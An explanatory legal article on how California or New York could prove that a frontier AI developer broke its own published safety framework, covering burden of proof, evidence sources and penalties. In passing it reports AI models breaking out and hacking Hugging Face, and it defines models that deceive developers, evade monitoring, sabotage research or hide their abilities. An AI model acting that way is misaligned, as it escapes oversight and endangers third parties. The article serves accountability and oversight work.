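# Proving that a frontier AI developer departed from its own safety framework

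## What the laws require and what counts as a departure

An AI developer's safety framework sets out how it tests its models for catastrophic risks and what it will do about the risks it finds. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, began publishing these frameworks voluntarily, before any statute bound them to the contents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) will impose the same duty from 1 January 2027. A developer departs from its framework when it does something the framework in force at the time prohibited or fails to do something it required. In both states, the Attorney General can then ask a court to impose a financial penalty.

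Both of the main disputes so far concern OpenAI. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released a new coding model. In November 2026 California sued the company after experimental OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI contests both accusations, and no court has made a finding on either.

### What a safety framework contains

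Frameworks tend to share the same parts, though they differ in wording and length. Each has risk categories, which are the kinds of harm the developer watches for, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. For each category, the developer sets one or more capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need extra measures. Tests, called evaluations, show whether a model has reached a threshold. If it has, the developer promises safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or tighter security around the model's weights, the numerical parameters someone would need to run a stolen copy. Approval rules specify who decides whether the safeguards are good enough. The developer usually also promises to publish some of its results, most often in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model.

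OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, includes cybersecurity as a risk category and "high" as a risk level. When the company released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). His statement made the classification public, and the dispute was over whether OpenAI had done everything required at that level. The Midas Project alleged that it had not. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53."

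### The duties in SB 53

The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers". The statute, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has begun to. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

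A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics: the use of recognised standards; capability thresholds; safeguards; review of those thresholds and safeguards before the developer releases a model or uses it extensively in-house; outside assessors; updates to the framework; security of unreleased weights; incident response; internal governance; and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight.

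SB 53 lists ten topics that a developer's framework must address but prescribes no particular standards for what developers disclose, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). In effect, each developer writes the rule against which a court will later measure it. If a company promises to run a named test before every release, the state can check whether it did, but a company that promises only to "consider appropriate testing" may be hard to catch in a departure, however careless its conduct. A developer whose framework omits one of the ten topics may also violate SB 53, but the violation would be publishing a deficient framework rather than departing from it, so the state would have to prove a different case.

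The text of SB 53 also leaves unclear which promises count. It defines the framework as a set of protocols for managing "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. If a company's published document also contains promises about lesser harms, such as leaks of personal data, the company could argue that breaking them does not breach the statutory framework.

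Developers may change their frameworks and must review them at least once a year. After a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules because of the break-outs that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anyone alleging a departure must therefore establish which version was in force at the time of the alleged departure, since the version now on the company's website may be different.

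A large developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework. A system card with this information is enough. To "deploy" a model here means to make it available to third parties, except when access is given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company can therefore train a model and use it internally for months before it must publish a report on it.

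For that period, the statute relies on confidential reports to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Frontier developers of any size must also report critical safety incidents to the same office by a set deadline. California's public-records law covers neither the summaries nor the incident reports.

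The term "critical safety incident" covers only four kinds of event. Three are unauthorised access to model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. According to The Next Web, which relied on reporting by Politico, the Hugging Face hack fell outside these rules and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. In August 2026 the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The duty to follow the framework is separate from the duty to report incidents. Since the framework has to cover the risks of internal use, a developer can depart from it during testing even when nothing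 reportable happens.

Finally, a large developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about its implementation of the framework or its compliance with it. The statute exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A company that departs from its framework can therefore commit a second violation if it tells the public, without a reasonable basis, that it is following the framework.

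### Who enforces SB 53, and with what

Only California's Attorney General can sue for a penalty under SB 53. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or fails to comply with its own framework. The court sets the penalty according to severity, up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause does not require actual harm, so a skipped test can be a violation even if the model later turns out to be harmless.

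The Assembly committee's list of deletions from earlier versions of the bill includes independent audits from 2030, a maximum penalty of $10 million, and public disclosure of risk assessments for models in internal use. The loss of the audits matters most for proof, because an auditor would have routinely examined internal records. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management and empowering government to verify what they claim. Verification is the weaker part of the law as enacted, because it relies on summaries that the developers write themselves, reports from employees and, in the end, litigation.

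The party with the burden of proof must convince the court of a fact or lose on that fact. In a penalty case, the Attorney General would bear this burden and would normally have to show that the fact is more likely than not to be true. A subpoena is an order to hand over documents or give testimony, and an official can issue an investigative subpoena before filing a lawsuit. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can force the other to produce documents and answer questions.

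California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and does not mention SB 53. The complaint nevertheless alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring the public that it tested its models under close monitoring in secure environments, which is close to alleging a departure from its safety framework. It also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has engaged constructively with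 the Attorney General's office (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026).

SB 53 leaves other laws in place, so a state can use a broken safety promise as evidence of deception without seeking a penalty under SB 53. But proof that OpenAI broke its "internal policies" would not by itself prove that it departed from its published framework, because those policies may include rules it never published.

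### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment brought the act close to SB 53, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and the same ten topics. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two framework duties identical, but one difference in wording could matter for proof. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, and a more detailed framework leaves more to check. New York also sets a shorter deadline for incident reports, raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for violations after the first, and covers only models developed, deployed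 or operated at least partly in the state. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write rules, possibly including further reporting duties. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with that office, naming their owners and contacts, and renew it every two years. The Attorney General enforces the framework duty, and the act expressly creates no right for private parties to sue. Unlike SB 53, it doesn't protect whistleblowers.

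Illinois has passed a similar law, which The Next Web describes as stronger than California's. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and developers can sign it to show how they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers that sign the Code as compliant with the state's rules, but SB 53 as enacted contains no such exemption.

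### Kinds of departure

Departures from a framework can take at least five forms. The examples here are invented.

- A test not run: the framework promises a biological-weapons evaluation before every major release, and the developer releases a model without one.
- A test run late: the developer carries out the evaluation, but two weeks after customers have begun to use the model.
- A threshold crossed without the promised safeguard: a model reaches the "high" level for cyberattacks, and the developer releases it without the monitoring it had promised for that level.
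- An approval by the wrong person or body: the head of product signs off on a release that the framework reserves for a safety committee.
- A promised finding not published: the developer undertakes to publish outside evaluators' conclusions and leaves them out of the system card.

How easily an outsider can detect a departure depends on where the evidence is. A failure to publish a promised finding is the easiest to detect, because an outsider only has to compare the framework with the system card, and both are public. The omission may still have an innocent explanation, since both statutes let a developer redact what it must to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, as long as it describes and justifies the redaction as far as those concerns allow.

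Outsiders can detect only some missing safeguards. A researcher can test a user-facing filter by sending the model a request that the filter ought to block, but no outsider can test safeguards such as the monitoring of a company's own AI agents. It is also hard for outsiders to show that a model has crossed a threshold, because the developer runs the tests that decide this. Altman's statement that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached "high" settled that question for one model. If OpenAI had rated the model just below "high", critics would have had to dispute the score before they could argue that safeguards were missing.

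Outsiders cannot easily tell a test that the developer never ran from one that it ran but did not mention. SB 53 requires summaries of assessments, but these can be short. A developer's silence about a test that its framework specifically promises is a good reason to ask questions, but it does not show whether the developer ran the test. Showing that a test was late is even harder, because the statute does not require the developer to give the date of any test, although the model report must include the release date. The test date is in the evaluation record, the internal record of the test's plan, settings, outputs and scores.

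An approval by the wrong body may leave no public record. The framework has to describe the company's governance, but neither state requires a developer to publish who approved a particular release. Proof would have to come from a witness to the decision or from a decision log, the internal record of who decided what and on what evidence. When a developer keeps a model for internal use, all five kinds of departure can stay hidden from the public, because developers must publish a model report only when they deploy a model.

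## Who must prove what, and how convincingly

To win a penalty for a departure, California's Attorney General would have to establish five facts, which lawyers call the elements of the claim:

1. SB 53 covers the company and the model.
2. A particular text of the framework was in force.
3. That text required a particular act.
4. The event that triggered the requirement occurred.
5. The company did not perform the act.

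This list follows from SB 53's duty to "comply with" the framework, although the statute does not set it out. The state must establish every item for its claim to succeed. Suppose a developer's framework promises a biological-weapons evaluation before every major release, and the state believes the developer released a model on 10 March without running one.

### What would prove each element

Company accounts usually show whether a developer meets the revenue test for coverage. Computing power is harder to prove, because the report that SB 53 requires with each release need not state how much the developer used in training. The figure has to come from the developer's training records or an outside expert's estimate. The legislature seems to have seen this difficulty. Under the text in AGORA's archive, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year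 and consider whether people other than the developer can verify whom the law covers. Intent can matter too, because a company that has only begun training is a frontier developer if it intends to use enough computing power to cross the threshold.

A company that has published a document as its SB 53 framework will struggle to deny that the law applies to it. In *Amaral v. Cintas Corp. No. 2* (2008), a California appeal over wages that workers claimed under Hayward's living-wage ordinance, the uniform company Cintas similarly disputed that it supplied "laundry services" to the city. The court pointed to Cintas's admission earlier in the lawsuit that it did.

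To prove which text was in force, the state needs a dated copy of the framework. SB 53 allows 30 days to publish a material change, so the version on the website and the version staff are following can differ for up to a month. If the developer in the example dropped the biological-weapons evaluation on 1 March and published the change on 25 March, it could argue that the framework no longer required the test on the day of release. The state could answer that the developer must follow its published framework, so the old text still applied. SB 53 does not settle the point, and the date the company approved the revision would be important evidence.

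Whether the text required the act is mostly a question of interpretation. In *Amaral*, the court treated the meaning of the ordinance as a legal question for judges and gave no weight to what city officials thought it meant. A framework is a private document, so a judge may be more willing to consider how the people who wrote and applied it understood it. The main danger is that the wording is too vague to enforce. The *Amaral* court contrasted two earlier disputes over employers' promises. In one, a promise to "consider" the commission rates that other insurers paid was too vague to create any duty. In the other, an implied promise not to demote someone without "good cause" was enforceable because courts could work out its meaning from other contexts. By analogy, a developer that promises to "consider" outside testing may have promised nothing enforceable, while industry standards could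 give "adequate" safeguards a definite meaning.

Some triggers are easy to prove. Release dates are public, so in the example only the word "major" leaves room for dispute. Proving that a model crossed a capability threshold usually requires internal test scores or an admission. A framework's wording can also make a trigger depend on a decision rather than a fact. If safeguards become mandatory when "leadership determines" that a model is dangerous, a company whose leadership never made that determination can argue that the duty never arose, whatever the scores were.

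The last element is usually the hardest to prove, because the state must show that something did not happen. The best evidence would be testimony from the people who would have run the test, together with evaluation records covering the period that contain no trace of it. The test's absence from the system card is much weaker evidence.

### The burden and the standard

SB 53's chapter on AI developers contains no clause on who must prove a departure or how convincingly. The act's only burden clause covers employees' retaliation claims, so California's general rules apply. Section 500 of the *California Code, Evidence Code* requires a party to prove each fact essential to its claim or defence. *Evidence Code section 115* requires proof by a preponderance of the evidence ("more likely than not") unless another law provides otherwise. The Attorney General therefore loses on any element where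 the evidence is evenly balanced.

Existing California cases suggest that a preponderance of the evidence is enough to impose SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million. In *P. v. First Fed. Credit Corp* (2002), where the Los Angeles District Attorney had sued a lender for misleading borrowers, the California Court of Appeal confirmed that this standard applies to civil penalties under the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and distinguished those penalties from punitive damages. In *Owen v. Sands* (2009), the Court of Appeal applied the same standard to a citation against a licence holder, because the only possible sanctions were civil penalties and orders to correct the problem. A developer could still argue that SB 53's penalty is a punishment and should require "clear and convincing" evidence, the stricter standard that California applies to punitive damages. That argument looks weak, but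 it remains available because neither case involved sums like SB 53's. The court in *First Federal* noted that the UCL caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, and SB 53's cap is 400 times higher.

California sometimes writes the standard of proof into a penalty law. *Financial Code section 5310*, for example, expressly requires the Attorney General to establish the right to a penalty by a preponderance of the evidence. SB 53 has no such clause, so the same standard applies through Evidence Code section 115.

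Which side must prove an exception often depends on where the legislature put it. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, describes a federal appeal over a $40 million trade-secrets verdict that was decided on this point. Federal law defines a trade secret as information that others cannot readily work out by proper means, so the plaintiff has to prove that they could not. Under California law, it is a defence that others could readily have worked the information out, and the defendant has to prove it. The plaintiff had dropped its California claims before trial, and the appeal court found a reversible error in the jury instructions.

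SB 53 has exceptions both within its definitions and in provisions separate from the duties it imposes. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that people could already find in substantially similar form outside AI models. Because this exclusion is part of the definition, the state might have to disprove it if a developer argued that a skipped test concerned only such information. The permission to redact published documents is separate from the duties, as is a provision that the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A developer relying on either would probably have to prove that it applied. No court has yet ruled on these questions.

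### Why probable steps can make a weak case

Section 500 assigns the burden fact by fact, so a court considers each element separately. Suppose that each of the five elements is 70% likely to be true and that they are independent. Each one passes the "more likely than not" test, but the probability that all five are true is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Evidence scholars call this the conjunction problem. The gap will seldom be this large in a framework case, because coverage and the release date are often close to certain, leaving only one or two elements in dispute.

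The rule does not help in this way with a chain of inferences inside a single element. Suppose the state has no direct evidence that the developer skipped the biological-weapons test, only a system card that omits it. The state reasons that the people who wrote the card had no result to report, that therefore no result existed anywhere in the company, and that therefore nobody had run the test. If each step is 75% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is only 42% likely (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75), and the state has not proved the element. At 80% for each step, the conclusion is 51% likely, which is barely enough. Judges and juries do not calculate like this, but a defence lawyer can make the same point by offering an innocent explanation at every step.

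If an engineer testifies that the team never ran the test, the court no longer has to follow a chain of inferences and only has to decide whether it believes the engineer. Separate pieces of evidence for the same conclusion also help, unless they all depend on the same assumption. For example, three articles that repeat one anonymous source add almost no support beyond what the source already provides.

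### When a court shifts the burden

A developer knows whether it ran a test, but the state has to find out. Courts can address this imbalance by shifting the burden of proof or the burden of producing evidence, which lawyers often confuse. *Sargent Fletcher, Inc. v. Able Corp* (2003), a California Court of Appeal decision, explains the difference. An aerospace manufacturer accused a subcontractor of using its trade secrets in an aircraft refuelling system, and wanted the subcontractor to prove that it had developed the system independently. The court refused to shift the burden of proof, which normally stays where it starts. But the burden of producing evidence can shift to the defendant once the plaintiff has offered enough evidence to support a finding in its favour (a prima facie case). The defendant then has to answer with evidence of its own or risk losing.

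In the biological-weapons example, the state might show that the developer promised the test in its framework and released the model on 10 March, and that an engineer on the responsible team knew of no test. The developer would then need to produce an evaluation record or a witness of its own. If it produced a record with a doubtful date, the state would still have to persuade the court that the test did not happen before the release.

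Courts sometimes go further and make the defendant prove the fact, as in *Amaral*. The defendant, Cintas, had mixed the city's laundry with other customers' and kept no record of who handled it, so nobody could tell which workers had worked on the city's contracts and qualified for the higher wage. The evidence suggested that every worker had most likely handled some of the city's laundry, and the court required Cintas to prove which workers had not. Cintas objected that the ordinance did not require it to keep records, but the court did not think this decisive, because the company's own business decision had made the facts impossible to trace.

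In *National Council Against Health Fraud, Inc. v. King Bio Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (2003), Justice Grignon refused to shift the burden of proof to the defendant. A private group had sued a seller of homeopathic remedies over advertising claims for 50 products. Its expert testified that homeopathy in general does not work, but the group offered no evidence about the seller's own products and wanted the seller to prove that they worked. Grignon wrote that courts shift the burden where there is a substantial probability of wrongdoing and the wrongdoing itself has made proof practically impossible. Proof was possible in this case because anyone could buy the remedies and test them. Grignon added that the court knew of no case in which the burden had shifted merely because someone had filed a complaint.

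The state could argue that a framework case is closer to the laundry case than to the remedies case. Outsiders cannot repeat a test to find out whether a developer ran it in March. The developer chose the promise, controls the records and could easily prove that it kept its word. The court in *Sargent Fletcher* mentioned an old line of cases with similar logic, in which a defendant prosecuted for working without a licence has to prove that the licence exists, because producing it takes no effort. A finished safety evaluation should be nearly as easy to produce. And if a developer chose not to keep a record of a promised test, it would have created the gap in the evidence itself, as in *Amaral*, even though SB 53 imposes no general duty to keep evaluation records.

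The developer has good arguments against shifting the burden of proof. The California Court of Appeal in *Sargent Fletcher* held that better access to evidence does not by itself justify a shift, because discovery equalizes access. It described the licence cases as unique to their context. An Attorney General can also demand documents before suing, which most private plaintiffs cannot do. In SB 53, the legislature wrote a special burden rule for retaliation claims but none for departures, which suggests that it wanted the ordinary rule for departures. *Amaral* also rested on the principle that injured people should receive compensation, whereas a penalty under SB 53 compensates nobody.

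The developer's handling of its records may decide whether a court shifts the burden of proof to it. In a dispute over a television series, Justice Mosk (2006), in *Sander/Moses Productions, Inc. v. NBC Studios, Inc*, refused to shift the burden to the studio because the studio had supplied the financial information and nothing suggested that it had withheld any. Mosk distinguished an earlier case in which a Roger Rabbit novelist alleged that Disney had repeatedly refused him access to its accounts. A developer that hands over complete evaluation records is therefore unlikely to face a shift. One that destroys or withholds them gives the state a much better argument for shifting the burden, and may also face an adverse inference. Ordinarily, the state should expect to carry the burden throughout and plan to build a prima facie case that forces the developer to answer.

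### Three legal routes

The state can challenge the same conduct in three ways. It can seek a penalty under SB 53 for the developer's failure to follow its framework or for a false statement about following it, or it can sue under the UCL for an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice.

| | Failure to follow the framework | False statement about following it | Unfair competition |
|---|---|---|---|
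| What the state must prove | The five elements | That the company made a materially false or misleading statement | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice |
| Knowledge or intent | Not an element; may bear on severity | Not an element, but the developer may raise good faith | Wilfulness bears on the amount |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million | $2,500 |
| Who can seek a penalty | Attorney General only | Attorney General only | Public prosecutors, including district attorneys |

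SB 53 does not require the state to prove that anyone knew about or intended a failure to follow the framework, so a developer that forgot a promised test would still be liable. California's legislature has included such a requirement in other laws. *Amaral* describes labour laws that penalise an employer only for "willful" or "knowing" violations, and others that penalise any violation but more heavily if it was deliberate. Since the penalty under SB 53 depends on severity, a court might set a higher one for a deliberate omission than for a scheduling mistake.

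Proving a false statement often requires proving the departure too. If a developer announces that it ran every promised test, the state has to show that the developer missed one and that the announcement was materially false or misleading. A false-statement claim is most useful where the framework is vague. Suppose a developer promises in its framework only to "consider" outside testing, but announces in its system card that outside experts tested the model. If none did, the state may be unable to prove a departure, but it still has a false statement. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk or the company's management of it, so the statement need not mention the framework. This second prohibition also applies to smaller frontier developers, although the act's penalty clause covers only large ones.

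The UCL is the broadest of the three. In *People v. Fremont Life*, the California Court of Appeal (2002) explained that a practice can violate the UCL by being "unlawful", "unfair" or "fraudulent", and that a violation of almost any state, federal or local law can make it "unlawful". In principle, the state could therefore use a breach of SB 53 to prove an unlawful practice. A developer would object that SB 53 has its own penalty, which only the Attorney General can seek, and that a district attorney should not be able to use the UCL to avoid this limit. The state would reply that SB 53 expressly preserves duties and remedies under other laws. If the state instead alleges deception, it must show a misleading statement, such as one in a blog post or sales document, but need not show a breach of the published framework.

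A related statute, the false advertising law, does include a mental element. The wording quoted in Grignon covers untrue or misleading statements that the seller knew, or should have known with reasonable care, to be so. California prosecutors can also require a business to produce the facts behind an advertising claim. If a developer advertises that it tests every model for dangerous biological knowledge, the Attorney General could demand evidence of those tests before suing. An inadequate answer does not prove the claim false, because the statute leaves the burden of proof with the prosecutor.

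### Counting violations

SB 53 limits the penalty to $1 million per violation but does not define what counts as one violation. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to publish four named findings with every release, then omits all four from three releases. The maximum penalty is $3 million if each release counts as one violation, or $12 million if each of the 12 missing findings does.

The penalty clause can be read to support two ways of counting violations. It penalises a developer that fails to publish "a compliant document", which suggests one violation per document, or three here. It also penalises a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and the state could argue that each missing finding broke a separate promise. The developer would reply that it made one promise per release, to publish its results. The state's argument would be stronger if the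 framework lists the four findings separately than if it promises "a summary of our findings".

SB 53 does not specify whether a developer that runs a model for 90 days without a promised safeguard has committed one violation or 90. The Financial Code provision limits the penalty for each day of a continuing violation, up to an overall maximum of $5 million. SB 53 has no such rule, so one violation is the safer assumption.

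New York's higher limit for repeat violations would widen the range. Morrison Foerster gives the limits as $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, so the same omissions would carry a maximum of $7 million or $34 million. This assumes that violations within one lawsuit can count as "subsequent" to each other.

Under the UCL, the maximum penalty would be $7,500 for three violations and $30,000 for 12. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant in the OpenAI case, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The suit names two OpenAI entities, so the total would double for any violation the state proved against both. These sums are trivial for a large AI company, but courts often count UCL violations by customer or transaction. Regulatory Oversight's *California AGs Verdict in Consumer Protection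 Trial Upheld* (2025) reports that the retailer Curacao committed 318,807 violations, one for each credit insurance policy it sold. If a court counted one violation for each customer who received a misleading safety claim, 4,800 customers would be enough to match SB 53's $12 million.

Many violations do not guarantee a high penalty. Curacao paid $25 per violation, about $8 million in total, out of a possible maximum of almost $800 million. In *First Federal*, the trial court found 300 violations of the UCL and 400 of the false advertising law, and imposed a $200,000 penalty out of a possible $1.75 million. The California Court of Appeal upheld that penalty and cited an earlier case in which a car-rental company used more than 500,000 misleading contracts and paid less than 20 cents for each.

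The court in *First Federal* also cited several decisions that require the defendant to prove why a penalty should be below the maximum. SB 53's wording is less favourable to the state because it makes the amount depend on severity, so a court may expect the Attorney General to offer some evidence of severity. A developer that skipped a test on a model that later proved harmless would still be wise to present its own evidence that the model was harmless.

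## Checking the framework against what the developer has published

An investigator can start without a subpoena, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety framework and a report on each new model. The investigator has to find the version of the framework that applied on the date in question, break it into checkable promises, and compare the system cards and public statements with those promises.

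### Finding the text in force

The developer's version history is the natural place to start. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a version number, a date (15 April 2025) and a change log. According to the log, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in this version and would handle it through other policies. A critic who relied on the earlier version to accuse the company in 2026 of skipping a persuasion test would be citing a promise that OpenAI had already withdrawn.

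Because the company writes its own change log, an investigator also needs copies that somebody else made at the time. ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial tracker of policy pages, recorded the web page for OpenAI's newer framework on 2 and 4 September 2026. Each copy has a capture time and a hash, a string of characters computed from the content, so altering the copy later would produce a different hash. Between those dates, OpenAI made a trivial change, replacing a link to an article about the Hugging Face incident with a link to the safety overview of its new model, GPT-6 Astra. With a series of such copies, an investigator can show that a sentence was on the page on one date and gone by another, though not exactly when it disappeared. A copy of the web page may also omit the linked PDF, which contains the framework's text.

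Another source is the justification that SB 53 requires a developer to publish for each material change to its framework. The statute does not define "material", so a developer can decide that a rewording was minor and publish no justification. In that case, only a comparison of the old and new copies will reveal the change.

Developers also revise system cards after release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the change log in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists revisions on 9, 22 and 29 September, including corrected scores on a health benchmark and appendices on other products. The required findings are due by the day of deployment. If a developer added one 19 days later, the current card would look complete, and only a copy from release day would prove the finding was late.

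### When a developer has two frameworks

OpenAI has two documents that could be called its safety framework. The older one is the Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 the company published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which states that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" for the purposes of California's act. In the announcement, OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

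For events since May, then, the Frontier Governance Framework is the text to check. A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework is probably not enforceable as part of the statutory framework, although breaking it could still make one of OpenAI's public statements misleading. The two documents overlap in places. On deployment governance, for example, the Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework. The state could argue that this makes the appendix binding, and OpenAI could answer that referring readers to further detail is not a promise.

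It is harder to identify which framework governed events between January and May, when SB 53 already applied but the Frontier Governance Framework did not yet exist. The Preparedness Framework is the obvious candidate, since it was public and OpenAI was assessing its models under it. It fits the statute imperfectly because it defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a far higher bar than SB 53's. Still, OpenAI would gain little by denying that this was its statutory framework. Unless it could point to another published document, it would be admitting that it had none, which is also a violation. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that when the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February of breaking the Preparedness Framework, the company disputed the meaning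 of a clause and did not argue that the document fell outside SB 53.

Anthropic also has two documents. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project's newsletter, reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 just before the law took effect and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary commitment. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. If so, the promises that are easiest to check are in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which SB 53 does not enforce.

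Using the wrong text can produce a false accusation. In the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a model with "critical" cybersecurity capability until it had specified matching safeguards. In September 2026 it announced that Astra had reached "critical". Those two facts alone do not establish a breach, because OpenAI had a different statutory framework by then, The Next Web had reported in August that the company was rewriting its safety rules, and the Astra card describes new safeguards for that level. Anyone alleging a departure would first need to find out what the Preparedness Framework required in September and whether it was legally binding.

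### Turning promises into tests

Frameworks mix promises with descriptions, hopes and background. For instance, OpenAI writes in the Frontier Governance Framework that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". OpenAI cannot violate that statement, whether or not it consults anyone.

It helps to rewrite each promise so that it states who must act, what triggers the duty, what they must do, by when, and what record the act should leave. If one of these is missing, the developer's lawyers will probably argue about the missing part. The table does this for three of OpenAI's clauses. The first is precise, the second is conditional, and the third depends on judgment.

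| | Publishing changes | Safeguards against misalignment | Appropriate mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Frontier Governance Framework, section 7.1 | Preparedness Framework, "high" cybersecurity level | Frontier Governance Framework, section 2.5 |
| Who must act | OpenAI, with its legal department overseeing | OpenAI; an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and company leaders decide | OpenAI |
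| Trigger | A material update to the framework | A model reaches "high" and OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale; OpenAI adds a third condition, long-range autonomy | A model poses a systemic risk |
| Act | Publish the changes and the reasons in a changelog | Have safeguards that meet the "high" standard | Apply "appropriate" mitigations and withhold the model if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
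| Deadline | 30 days after the update | Not stated in the clause; presumably before large-scale internal use | Before deployment |
| Expected record | Dated public changelog; papers for the board's safety committee | Safeguards Report; note of the group's decision | Written justification for accepting the risk |
| Can anyone prove it was broken? | Yes, mostly from public copies | Yes, but only with internal records and an agreed trigger | Rarely, except for a missing justification |

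The changelog clause is the easiest to test. If two archived copies differ in substance, the later one is more than 30 days old, and OpenAI has published no changelog entry, that comes close to proving a departure. OpenAI could still say the change was not material, but the argument would be about text that everyone can read.

Under the misalignment clause, the state has to prove that the clause's condition was met before it can prove a breach. A developer can therefore defend itself by showing either that it had the safeguards or that it never needed them. OpenAI made the second argument in February.

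The words "appropriate", "acceptable" and "sufficiently" in the third clause all call for judgment. If a model caused harm, the state could say that the mitigations were inadequate, and OpenAI could reply that they had looked adequate on the evidence it had at the time. The state would have a clear case only if OpenAI had concluded internally that the risk was unacceptable and deployed the model anyway. However, OpenAI also promises in the same section to "document a justification" for accepting the risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. Whether such a document exists is a question of fact, so an investigator faced with a vague clause should look nearby for procedural promises like this one.

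A developer can dispute a violation even when its framework sets a numerical threshold. Gallagher describes how xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, adopted a threshold in August 2025 under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. One week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a score of 71.9%. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, but the same dispute would arise today. The score establishes whether the model exceeded the threshold, and the investigator then has to check whether the framework contains the exception the company relies on.

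### The February 2026 allegation: GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, three kinds of protection apply to a model that reaches the "high" level for cybersecurity: stricter security controls, safeguards against misuse for external deployment, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff, sabotaging research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that the model had reached the "high" level but that OpenAI did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place before releasing it.

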